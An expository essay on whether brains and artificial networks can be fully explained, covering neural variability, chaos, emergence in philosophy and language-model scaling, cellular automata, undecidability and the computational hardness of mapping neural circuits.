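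The same signals continued when the mice looked at pictures. Responses to repeated showings of one picture differed mainly in overall strength, which the mouse's facial movements partly predicted. Stringer and colleagues suggest that what earlier experiments of this kind reported as noise may have been mostly information about the animal's behaviour. Their own figures support a weaker claim, since most of the shared variance remained unpredicted. The unpredicted part might reflect movements the camera could not see, or internal states such as hunger.

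*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to much of the brain. It combines recordings of 75,708 clearly separated neurons in 279 brain areas, taken from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The mice turned a wheel to move a picture to the centre of a screen. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, whereas the side on which the picture appeared affected far fewer neurons.

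How much neural activity looks like noise also depends on the analysis. *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues, 2025) used video to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons in mice that had learned to lick left or right after hearing tones. For one neuron in the medulla, at the base of the brain, the positions of the nose, tongue and jaw predicted 44 per cent of the variance. A compressed version of the whole video predicted 68 per cent, and an artificial network trained directly on the video predicted 83 per cent. The unexplained share fell from 56 to 17 per cent without any new measurement of the mouse.

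This neuron was unusually predictable. With the compressed video, the average was about 18 per cent in the medulla and 10 per cent in the midbrain. Some neurons with very reliable responses could not be predicted from movement, apparently because they responded to the tones. Models that also include the task or the state of the brain can do better. In *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* (2025), a model of one region at the front of the mouse brain predicts 33 per cent of the variance on average and more than 85 per cent for some neurons. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* (2025) reports 53 per cent for the average activity of six visual areas, though averaging over neurons removes much of the noise specific to each neuron.

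Movement can predict neural activity without causing it. Wang and colleagues found that activity in the medulla tends to come before the movement it predicts, as one would expect of a region that controls the face, while activity in touch areas tends to come after. A change in alertness could also drive both facial movement and activity in the visual cortex. In all these cases, a camera and a better model explained some of the variability that had been unexplained. Nobody knows how much of the remainder is irreducible, because unexplained variance looks the same whether it comes from chance or from something unmeasured.

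### Climate, weather and single choices

Meteorologists can explain why July is warmer than January in Paris, even though they cannot forecast the weather on a particular day six months ahead. The Earth's tilt shifts the average and the range of temperatures. Scientists could explain a chaotic brain equally well with a theory that predicts how often a neuron fires, which neurons tend to fire together and how these patterns change after an intervention, but not the time of each spike.

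Researchers can already explain some features of chaotic networks, even though they can't forecast the networks' activity far ahead. Shen and Hu propose a formula that uses a network's weights and a few averages to calculate how strongly each pair of units will vary together. It matched their simulations even when the network was chaotic. Researchers can therefore work out how stronger connections would change the network's patterns of activity.

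Brains may also average away much of their noise. If each of 10,000 neurons carries the same signal with independent noise, their average is 100 times less noisy than any one of them. In the seminar *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer reported recordings of some 20,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Individual neurons were unreliable, but their combined activity was enough to distinguish lines whose angles differed by about 0.34 degrees, a difference nearly 100 times smaller than mice detect in behavioural tests. An explanation of how the mouse sees angles may therefore not need to account for every spike.

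The comparison with climate is less helpful for explaining why an animal made one particular choice. On some trials in the experiment by Meshulam and colleagues, the screen showed no picture, although one side was still correct. The mice earned a reward on 58.7 per cent of these trials, because they had noticed which side was usually correct at that stage of the session. That explains why they did better than chance, but not why a given mouse turned the wheel left on a given trial.

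An animal's choice can sometimes be partly predicted in advance. In the licking experiment, a program analysed video from before the mouse responded. Given one left trial and one right trial, it identified which was which about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the alternatives are almost evenly balanced, however, a few spikes might decide between them. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* (2013) cites experiments in which rodents detected the electrical stimulation of a single cortical neuron, so activity in one cell can affect what an animal does. That stimulation caused a rapid burst of spikes, so a single spike might not be enough.

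When a choice is nearly even, a good explanation can give the odds and the reasons they were close. A detailed enough recording might show afterwards what decided it, but nobody could have predicted the outcome long in advance. This limit matters when the individual outcome is important. Someone who accepts one job offer over another may live in a different city for decades, and the average of many similar decisions can't be used to predict which city.

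Quantum mechanics could make this limit stricter. On the usual interpretation, it gives only probabilities for some events, and no hidden fact determines their outcomes. Such events can affect neurons. A light-sensitive cell in the eye can respond to a single photon, and whether it absorbs that photon is a matter of quantum chance. If cortex is chaotic, it might amplify other quantum events too, and then even a perfect measurement of its present state would not be enough to predict its exact future. But random thermal motion of molecules already disturbs ion channels and synapses, so quantum chance would probably make little difference to what scientists can forecast in practice. They could also still explain why some outcomes are more likely than others.

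### Repeating the run of an artificial network

Artificial networks have no synapses that fail at random, but a language model's output can still vary. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the program usually picks one with a random-number generator. Fixing the generator's starting number, or always taking the most probable word, removes this source of variation.

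Rounding can still cause two runs to differ. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the chips that run large models split long sums among many processors, and the order of addition can vary with the workload. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. The new word then becomes part of the model's input, so the rest of the answer may diverge. With the same software and hardware, a fixed order of arithmetic and fixed sampling, the run repeats exactly. The company that runs a commercial service can control all of these settings, but its customers often can't.

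A network that always gives the same output for the same input can still be sensitive to small changes in that input. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can change how a network labels it. If each of 20 layers doubled a small difference, the difference would be about a million times larger after the last layer. Strictly speaking, chaos concerns growth that continues indefinitely, which cannot happen in a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers and stops. It can happen in an artificial network that feeds its activity back into itself, as the 1988 model does.

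Both brains and artificial networks can be sensitive to small differences, but this sensitivity hinders the study of artificial networks less. Researchers can save a network's complete state, run it forward, then restore that state and run it again with one unit changed. If they keep the sampling and arithmetic fixed, every difference between the two runs comes from that change, however large the difference becomes. By contrast, London's team had to infer the effect of a spike in the rat by comparing many moments that were never quite the same.

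## Emergent properties of brains and networks

A brain can remember a face and a language model can translate French, though no single neuron or unit can do so alone. People often call such properties of the whole emergent. G. H. Lewes coined the word in 1875, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*. Some conclude that studying neurons or units will never explain cognition, however complete the measurements are.

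Having a property that the parts lack is too common to show a limit on scientific explanation. The philosopher David Chalmers remarks that filing cabinets and decks of cards have such properties. His *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) separates two narrower ideas, and *Strong and weak emergence* (2006) gives a later version of the distinction. A property is strongly emergent if it does not follow, even in principle, from the parts and their laws. A weakly emergent property does follow, but someone who knew only the laws would not expect it. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, uses a more exact test than surprise. A property is weakly emergent if one can derive it only by simulating the interactions step by step.

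### Weak emergence in the Game of Life

The standard example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. In a horizontal row of three live cells, the two end cells have one live neighbour each and die. The middle cell has two and survives, while the cells directly above and below it have three each and come alive. The row has become a column, and the next step turns it back into a row.

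Other patterns are much harder to predict. The R pentomino has five live cells in a shape a little like the letter R. Bedau asks whether it will grow forever, and the only way to find out is to run the game. The pattern spreads and scatters debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Every step follows from the rules, and a person could check each one by hand.

Such a run derives the outcome but hardly explains it, for the reason Gao and Ganguli gave about their imagined brain model. It shows that the pattern settles without giving anyone a way to reason about it. Some emergent patterns do provide a way. The debris includes gliders, groups of five live cells that reappear in the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. A person who knows this can predict, without running the steps, that a glider will be 100 cells away diagonally after 400 steps if nothing gets in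 its way. The rules don't mention gliders or movement, but knowing about both helps a person understand the game.

Philosophers disagree about whether weak emergence is a fact about systems or only about the people who study them. Bedau defines it in terms of what one can derive. Critics hold that such a definition concerns knowledge, while *Strengthening Weak Emergence* defends a reading on which it concerns the systems themselves. On either reading, a weakly emergent property follows from the system's parts.

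Chalmers also gives artificial networks as examples of emergence, since their complicated behaviour comes from simple interactions between simple units. Their behaviour cannot be strongly emergent, because it follows from the input and the weights by ordinary arithmetic. Nobody designed brains to work this way, so it is a more open question whether their behaviour is strongly emergent.

### Broad's claim about chemistry

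Strong emergence was once a respectable position in the philosophy of science, and a British school of philosophers defended it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the most developed version is in C. D. Broad's 1925 book *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*. For Broad, a property of a whole was emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation and in other combinations. A clock has no such properties, because a person who knew how springs and wheels behave elsewhere could work out how the clock would run.

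Broad thought that chemical compounds were different, as far as anyone then knew. Chemists could study silver and chlorine separately, and in all their other compounds, and still have to examine a sample of silver chloride to learn its properties. He accepted that the parts and their arrangement completely determine the properties of the whole, since silver and chlorine always give the same result when they combine in the same way. But he thought the law connecting the parts to those properties was an additional law of nature that chemists could learn only from the compound.

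In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992), the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argues that this position was coherent and declined because of advances in science, not philosophical objections. Erwin Schrödinger published the central equation of quantum mechanics in 1926, a year after Broad's book. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to show why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. When the atoms are close, each electron can spread around both nuclei, and the energy of the pair is lowest at a particular distance. Separating the atoms from there takes energy, so they stay together. This explanation uses the same equation that describes a single atom, with no extra law for molecules.

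Heitler and London's method underestimated the strength of the bond by about a third. By the 1960s, calculations were so accurate that when one disagreed with the best measurement, a new measurement confirmed the calculation. Chemists still rely on approximations for large molecules, and some philosophers of chemistry think these partly assume the molecular shapes they are supposed to derive. Even so, few people now cite chemical bonds as evidence for strong emergence.

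Broad could not see how a derivation for silver chloride would go, and all previous attempts had failed, but the obstacle was a missing theory. This weakens the common argument that nobody will ever see how neurons produce thought because nobody can see it now. However, the success with hydrogen does not show that a derivation exists for thought.

Quantum chemistry does not answer everything Broad asked. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could also see atoms. He thought the archangel might know the exact structure of ammonia but could not predict its smell without having smelled it. Physics has since explained much about how ammonia behaves, including how it affects other molecules, but Broad's problem about the experience of its smell remains, and consciousness is still the leading candidate for strong emergence.

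### Anderson's "More Is Different"

In *More Is Different*, published in *Science* in 1972, the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that the behaviour of large things reduces to simple fundamental laws. But he denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world.

One of his examples was ammonia. Its three hydrogen atoms form a triangle, with the nitrogen atom on one side. The nitrogen passes through to the other side and back tens of billions of times a second, so on average it spends equal time on each side. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly. A sugar molecule is so large that it practically never switches between its left-handed and right-handed forms. The laws governing molecules are almost exactly the same for both forms, yet living things make sugar of only one handedness. No one could work out which from the laws alone, because it depends on the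 history of life.

Anderson concluded that each level of size and complexity needs its own research and concepts, and that psychology is not just applied biology. His conclusion does not require strong emergence. Chalmers distinguishes between deducing a fact from the low-level laws and deducing it from all the low-level facts. We could deduce the handedness of the molecules in a bowl of sugar from the positions of all its atoms, but not from the laws alone.

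Artificial networks fit Anderson's account well. Nanda and colleagues wrote the rules for training their modular-addition network, but they found the dial-like rotations it uses to add only by examining the trained weights. In principle they could have derived these rotations from the rules, the starting weights and the examples, but that would have required working through the whole of training by hand. Anderson's argument is therefore a good reason to study the trained network rather than the training procedure, but it gives no reason to think the trained network can't be explained.

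### Whether higher-level causes do any work

If everything a brain does follows from its physical parts, explanations in terms of thoughts or circuits may seem redundant. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that mental causes have effects only if they reduce to physical ones. Suppose that thirst makes a woman reach for a glass. Her thirst depends on a pattern of activity in her neurons, and that activity is already enough to move her arm. If thirst is something more than the activity, it contributes nothing to the movement. The movement could instead have two separate and sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment, but it would be strange if this happened every time anyone acted. Or the neural activity might not be enough, but then some physical events would lack sufficient physical causes.

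The main reply is that thirst and the firing of neurons do not compete as causes. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and is shown a scarlet patch. The scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson patch, so "because it was red" is the better explanation. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two are not separate causes. Thirst may likewise be something that many slightly different patterns of firing have in common, any of which would have led the woman to reach for the glass.

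In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) recognises a weak form of emergence, compatible with everything being physical, in which a feature has some, but not all, of the causal powers of the physical state it depends on. For instance, redness can cause a pigeon trained to peck at red things to peck, but it cannot trigger a detector that responds only to scarlet. The feature then has real effects without adding a new force to physics.

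A defender of Kim can answer that this justifies choosing one description over another but does not show that the higher level has causal powers of its own. The choice of description is what matters for a mechanistic explanation, because the aim is to predict what will happen after a change. To predict that the pigeon will peck at crimson, we need to know that it pecks at red, not just that it pecks at scarlet.

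A believer in strong emergence can instead deny Kim's assumption that physical events always have sufficient physical causes. Certain arrangements of matter would then behave in ways that the laws for their parts don't predict. Chalmers thought this idea was coherent but knew of no compelling evidence for it. He thought quantum measurement was the most likely place to find strong emergence of this kind. No experiment has shown that being part of a brain makes neurons depart from ordinary physics.

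### Measuring causal emergence

In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi answered Kim's argument with a calculation. They claimed that a coarse-grained description, which has fewer variables than the detailed description it replaces, can have stronger causal relationships. They called this causal emergence.

Their measure, effective information, comes from an imagined experiment. Someone sets a system to a state chosen at random and observes the next state. Effective information is the amount that the next state reveals about the choice. Its unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In symbols it is

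EI = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> T<sub>ij</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(T<sub>ij</sub> / q<sub>j</sub>)

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of choosing state i, T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that state i leads to state j, and q<sub>j</sub> is the overall probability of ending in state j.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives the example of a system with eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, it moves at random to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. State 8 always stays where it is. If the experimenter chooses all eight states equally often, the system also ends in each of them equally often, so every q<sub>j</sub> is 1/8. Each of the first seven states then contributes log<sub>2</sub>(8/7), or about 0.193 bits, and state 8 contributes log<sub>2</sub>(8), which is 3 bits. The average is

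(7 × 0.193 + 3) / 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

Hoel then merges states 1 to 7 into a single state, A, and renames state 8 as B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If the experimenter chooses A and B equally often, the choice can be identified with certainty from the next state, and effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the coarse description is better than the detailed one. Hoel compares the coarse description to an error-correcting code, which sends a message reliably through a noisy channel by using only signals that the receiver cannot confuse.

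The two experiments used different inputs, however. Choosing A and B equally often means choosing state 8 half the time and each of the other seven states one time in 14. With those inputs, q<sub>j</sub> in the eight-state description is 1/14 for states 1 to 7 and 1/2 for state 8. Each of the first seven states then contributes log<sub>2</sub>(14/7), and state 8 contributes log<sub>2</sub>(2). Both equal 1 bit, so the eight-state description also gives 1 bit. If the experimenter instead chooses B one time in eight, the two-state description gives only 0.54 bits.

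| How often the experimenter chooses state 8 (B) | Eight-state description | Two-state description |
|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the eight-state figure from the upper row with the two-state figure from the lower row, so the whole gain came from the difference in inputs. The same holds for other systems, because merging states can never increase the information if the inputs match. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

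Hoel acknowledged in a 2016 paper that moving to a coarser description "warps" the distribution of interventions, and suggested that nature may sometimes supply inputs with that distribution itself. In a detailed criticism, Frederick Eberhardt and Lee reply that whether nature does so has to be checked for each system. Until then, the theory identifies only a potential for causal emergence.

Eberhardt and Lee also object that the method merges states with different effects. In another of Hoel's examples, state 1 never leads to states 6 or 7, while state 4 leads to one of them three times in seven, but the highest-scoring description still treats states 1 and 4 as the same. They compare this to total cholesterol. If the two main types of cholesterol have opposite effects on the heart, the effect of raising the total depends on which type went up, so "raising cholesterol" is not one definite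 intervention. They also show that merging states before following the system for two steps can give a different result from merging them afterward. The emergent description may therefore depend on how often someone measures the system.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, to what he took to be a claim by Hoel and his colleagues that scientific reductionism is false. Hoel answered in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. Researchers also applied the theory to data, including protein networks from more than 1,800 species, in an analysis described in the long review *Emergence* (2025). According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later versions of the theory require the coarse states to score highly and to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

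In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) accepts that the original theory needed uniform inputs to detect causal emergence and offers a new version that he says does not. This version discards coarse descriptions that misrepresent how the system changes over time, and it credits several levels instead of only the best one. He also cites earlier work that found gains across many measures of causation, a result that *Consilience in Causation* reports in detail.

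In its information-theoretic form, the new score is the old quantity divided by the logarithm of the number of states, which is the maximum information that number of states can carry. This gives the coarse description an advantage when the inputs match. If the experimenter chooses state 8 half the time, the eight-state description scores 1/3, because it carries 1 bit out of a possible 3, and the two-state description scores 1/1. But both carry 1 bit, and only the divisor differs. The two-state description is simpler because it leaves out distinctions among states 1 to 7 that don't affect what happens next, so a person who knew all eight states would lose only convenience.

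Hoel now says that causal emergence can occur when the higher level reduces completely to the lower one. On that reading, causal emergence is a proposed method for choosing the best level of description, and neuroscientists could use it. In 2016 he suggested measuring effective information in larger and larger groups of neurons to find the scale at which brain circuits work. The result would depend partly on how often the researchers chose each pattern of stimulation.

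### Emergent abilities of language models

AI researchers use "emergent" in another sense. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models did no better than chance over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at larger sizes. This definition compares models with one another and does not concern how a model's parts produce its behaviour, so an ability could be emergent even if researchers understood exactly how each model worked.

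Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers keep score. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that an answer of L tokens counts only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p<sup>L</sup>. For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

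| Accuracy per token | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If an answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model whose accuracy per token improves steadily will appear to learn nothing for a long time and then learn the task suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved much more smoothly with model size. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks just by choosing a stricter score.

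All-or-nothing scoring is often what matters, since a telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. The jump in performance may well be real to a user even if its cause is gradual. But in that case, anyone who measures per-token accuracy in smaller models and knows how the answers are scored can roughly predict the jump.

Some thresholds come from a network's structure rather than from how its performance is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Adding the last layer it needs makes a new circuit possible. This is a counterexample to the claim that all such jumps are mirages, but the researcher could still explain it precisely by working out what each layer contributes.

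Nanda's network shows that a sudden change in behaviour can hide a gradual internal one. The researchers tracked periodic patterns in its weights and found that the network had been building its method for some time, while still relying on memorised answers, before its accuracy on unfamiliar sums suddenly rose.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that a jump in a score is the wrong evidence for emergence. In complex systems science, a property is emergent when a few higher-level variables can replace a very detailed description, as temperature and pressure replace the motions of the molecules in a gas. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find such variables inside it. Nanda's network is a fair candidate by this standard, since a handful of angles describe most of what its weights do. That description is evidence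 of emergence and also explains how the network adds.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also covers jumps in ability that some researchers say persist under smoother scores. Researchers still don't agree on a definition of emergence. Scoring can create a jump, but some thresholds have other causes, so each reported case needs its own investigation. An unforeseen ability shows that forecasters lacked a good enough theory of how models change with size, and this gap is temporary unless someone proves otherwise.

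### Whether emergence limits explanation

If a property were strongly emergent, no amount of knowledge about the parts would be enough to deduce it. Scientists might still explain a great deal. If Broad had been right about silver chloride, chemists would have had to learn its properties by experiment, but could then have used them to predict the behaviour of every other sample. Chalmers expects something similar for consciousness, with additional basic laws that connect physical states to experiences. The behaviour of artificial networks cannot be strongly emergent, and nobody has confirmed an example of strong emergence in the behaviour of brains.

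A weakly emergent property can, by definition, be deduced from the parts, but the deduction may be very long. In Conway's Game of Life, recognizing a pattern such as the glider can shorten it, but nobody knows how to predict what the R pentomino will do without running every step. Establishing a principled limit would require a proof that no shortcut exists or that no method could reliably find one, and calling a property emergent does not provide that proof.

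## Mathematical limits on prediction and on the search for explanations

Mathematicians have proved that some shortcuts do not exist. These proofs are the best candidates for limits in principle, because no new instrument can overturn them. But each theorem applies only to a precisely defined class of systems and questions, which may not include brains or artificial networks.

### Rules that one can only run

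The physicist Stephen Wolfram based a claim about missing shortcuts on cellular automata, a family of simple programs that includes the Game of Life. The simplest consist of a single row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. In rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if the three old values were 111, 100 or 000, and otherwise becomes 1. Starting from a single 1, with zeros everywhere else, the rule gives:

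| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0000001 |
| 1 | 0000011 |
| 2 | 0000111 |
| 3 | 0001101 |
| 4 | 0011111 |
| 5 | 0110001 |
| 6 | 1110011 |

Rule 128 is much easier to predict. A cell becomes 1 only if all three old values were 1, so every run of 1s loses a cell at each end. Without running the program, anyone can work out that a run of 101 will vanish after 51 steps. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for rule 110. Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its future state faster than running it step by step. He suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why scientists struggle to understand complex systems.

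Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that scientists rarely need every detail. They tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules by merging neighbouring cells into blocks and looking for a simpler rule that the blocks obey exactly. One success was rule 146, whose patterns look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 only if the old values were 111, 100 or 001. They merged the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. When observed every third step, the blocks follow rule 128, which is easy to predict.

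The reason can be checked by hand. Under rule 146, three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s. A run of three or more 1s therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, and such runs never form from shorter ones. A run of 101 shrinks to a single cell after 50 steps, however erratically the surrounding cells change.

The search found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. It failed for the other 16, including the random-looking rule 30, and Israeli and Goldenfeld do not know whether this was for a deep reason or for lack of computing power. Even when the search succeeds, the coarse version can be as complicated as the original. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 that they consider proven to be irreducible. The one predictable coarse version they found for it depends on the fact that the pattern 01010 can never appear after the start. This is a correct prediction about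 an irreducible system, but it has little use. Rule 146 has a more useful coarse description, but it is only suspected of being irreducible.

In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the same physicists argue that almost any automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale. An automaton whose detailed behavior is irreducible may therefore still have a simple theory at a coarser scale, though researchers have to find a coarse description that answers a question they care about. If an artificial network were irreducible, people could still predict its behavior by running every step, since this usually takes little compute. But they could not meet Feynman's benchmark for understanding, which requires working out the result without running the network.

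### Questions that no single procedure can answer

Rule 110 and the Game of Life can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting pattern. Some questions about their distant future are therefore as hard as the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. The proof is short:

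1. Suppose that someone has such a procedure, H.
2. Use H to write a new program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input.
3. If H answers "it stops", D enters an endless loop. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

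A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single procedure answers all of them correctly. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) describes Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine whether a program squares its input. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, so people can still work out what a particular trained network computes, as Nanda's team did with a network that adds.

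Undecidable questions also arise in physics. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) dates the first properly formulated example to 1986. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving through a suitable three-dimensional arrangement of forces can act as a computer. The digits of its position serve as the memory, and its motion rewrites them. Even if the starting position is known exactly, there is no general method for answering questions about where the particle eventually goes. Ordinary chaotic systems, by contrast, are hard to predict because of small errors in the starting state.

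Gu and colleagues extended such results to large-scale properties. They studied the Ising model, a grid of cells called spins that each have the value 0 or 1 and interact with their neighbours. Physicists invented it to describe magnets, and others have used it to model neural activity. The team designed the interactions so that successive bands of spins in the grid's lowest-energy state record successive steps of a cellular automaton. They then added blocks of spins that become all 0 or all 1 depending on the automaton's cells. As a result, the proportion of spins with the value 1, called the magnetisation, depends on the result of the automaton's computation. A general method for calculating the magnetisation of such grids would solve an undecidable problem, so none exists.

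Gu and colleagues think this supports Anderson's view that the fundamental laws alone are not enough to understand large-scale order. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves a similar result for quantum materials. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a material from its lowest energy state to the next. No general procedure can determine from the interactions between particles whether an infinitely large material has a gap.

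Moore's result requires a particle whose position has infinitely many digits, and the other two proofs require an infinite grid. Brains and artificial networks have neither. The noise at synapses shows that digits far past the decimal point in a neuron's voltage cannot reliably store anything, and computers keep a fixed number of digits. A system with a finite number of states and fixed rules must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. On a 10 by 10 grid, the Game of Life has 2<sup>100</sup> possible patterns, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. One can always find out whether a given pattern will die out by running it until it does or until a pattern recurs.

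Results about infinite systems can still be a guide to finite ones. According to *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009), a truly abrupt change, such as a jump in a magnet's magnetisation, can occur only in an infinite system. In a large finite magnet, the change is steep enough to look abrupt. Undecidability also has a counterpart in finite systems. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) points out that a finite search can settle questions about a finite system in principle, but may need more time, memory or energy than anyone has. At a billion steps per second, going through every pattern on the 10 by 10 grid would take about 40 trillion years.

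### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some people conclude from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a mind can never understand itself. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, with axioms that a computer could list, leaves some true statements of arithmetic unproved. He also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. If the brain is a system of this kind, the argument goes, some truths about itself must be beyond its reach. (The philosopher J. R. Lucas drew a different conclusion from the theorem in 1961, that minds are not machines.)

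The argument is mistaken because describing a mechanism does not require proving every truth. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a system from containing a complete description of itself. Programmers write short programs that print their own full text, and Gödel's proof works because the rules for proving things in arithmetic can be described in arithmetic.

A brain is also probably not a consistent formal system, since people hold contradictory beliefs. Even if it were, the theorem would only make certain statements unprovable within that system, such as the statement that it is consistent. Nobody has shown that an explanation of how people remember faces would be one of them. In neuroscience, thousands of people use computers to study brains other than their own, so the field does not depend on one mind inspecting itself. The argument is even weaker against explanations of artificial networks,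 because people are trying to explain the network, which does not have to explain itself.

Self-prediction does have a more modest limit, which resembles Turing's proof. If a man tells a woman that she will order tea, she can order coffee to prove him wrong. He might still predict her choice correctly if he kept the prediction from her. Announcing a prediction can change the outcome, but this does not prevent anyone from explaining how she chose.

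### How many experiments a brain might need

Some questions about finite systems are answerable in principle but intractable, meaning that the number of steps needed in the worst case grows too fast with the size of the system to be practical. Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size n, such as n<sup>2</sup>. For 100 neurons, a method that takes n<sup>2</sup> steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, and that number doubles with each additional neuron.

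For many problems, checking an answer is easy but no fast way of finding one is known. Suppose a host has a list of which guests know each other and wants to find 50 who all know each other. Anyone can quickly check a proposed group, but finding one among thousands of guests may be very hard. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with fast solutions, and NP is the class in which a "yes" can be checked quickly once someone supplies the evidence. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. The guest problem is NP-hard when the group can be any size. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, but nobody has proved it.

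*An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) applies this theory to a hypothetical neuroscientist with nearly ideal equipment. She studies one animal performing one task, knows its connectome, and can silence or stimulate any set of neurons while recording the rest. After each experiment, she notes whether the animal performed the task correctly. A set of neurons is sufficient if the behaviour survives when she silences all other neurons. A set is vital if it shares at least one neuron with every sufficient set, so silencing it always abolishes the behaviour.

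Ramaswamy calls an understanding comprehensive only if it quickly yields answers to six questions about such sets. The questions include which sufficient set is smallest, which single neurons are vital, and how many minimal vital sets of a given size there are. He concludes that, unless P equals NP, every method for answering any of these questions will sometimes need exponentially many experiments.

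His proof supports a slightly weaker conclusion. If P and NP differ, no method can always keep the work below a fixed power of the number of neurons, but the work could still grow more slowly than exponentially unless a stronger conjecture also holds. The proof covers the combined work of choosing, running and interpreting experiments, so it doesn't exclude a method that needs few experiments followed by an enormous calculation.

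The worm *C. elegans* gives an idea of the numbers. Its 302 neurons form 2<sup>302</sup> subsets, or about 8 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Silencing neurons only one or two at a time requires just

302 + (302 × 301)/2 = 45,753

experiments. At 30 seconds each, the pace at which Randi's team stimulated neurons, these would take about 16 days, divided among many worms. Adding every group of three would bring the total to about 4.6 million experiments and more than four years. But if four neurons can each trigger a reflex on their own, removing up to three of them will never abolish it.

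A problem can be tractable even when it has a huge number of possible solutions. Ramaswamy mentions road maps, on which the number of routes between two towns can grow exponentially with the number of junctions. Navigation software still finds the shortest route quickly because it can rule out most routes without examining them. His proof was needed to show that no similar method works for all neural circuits.

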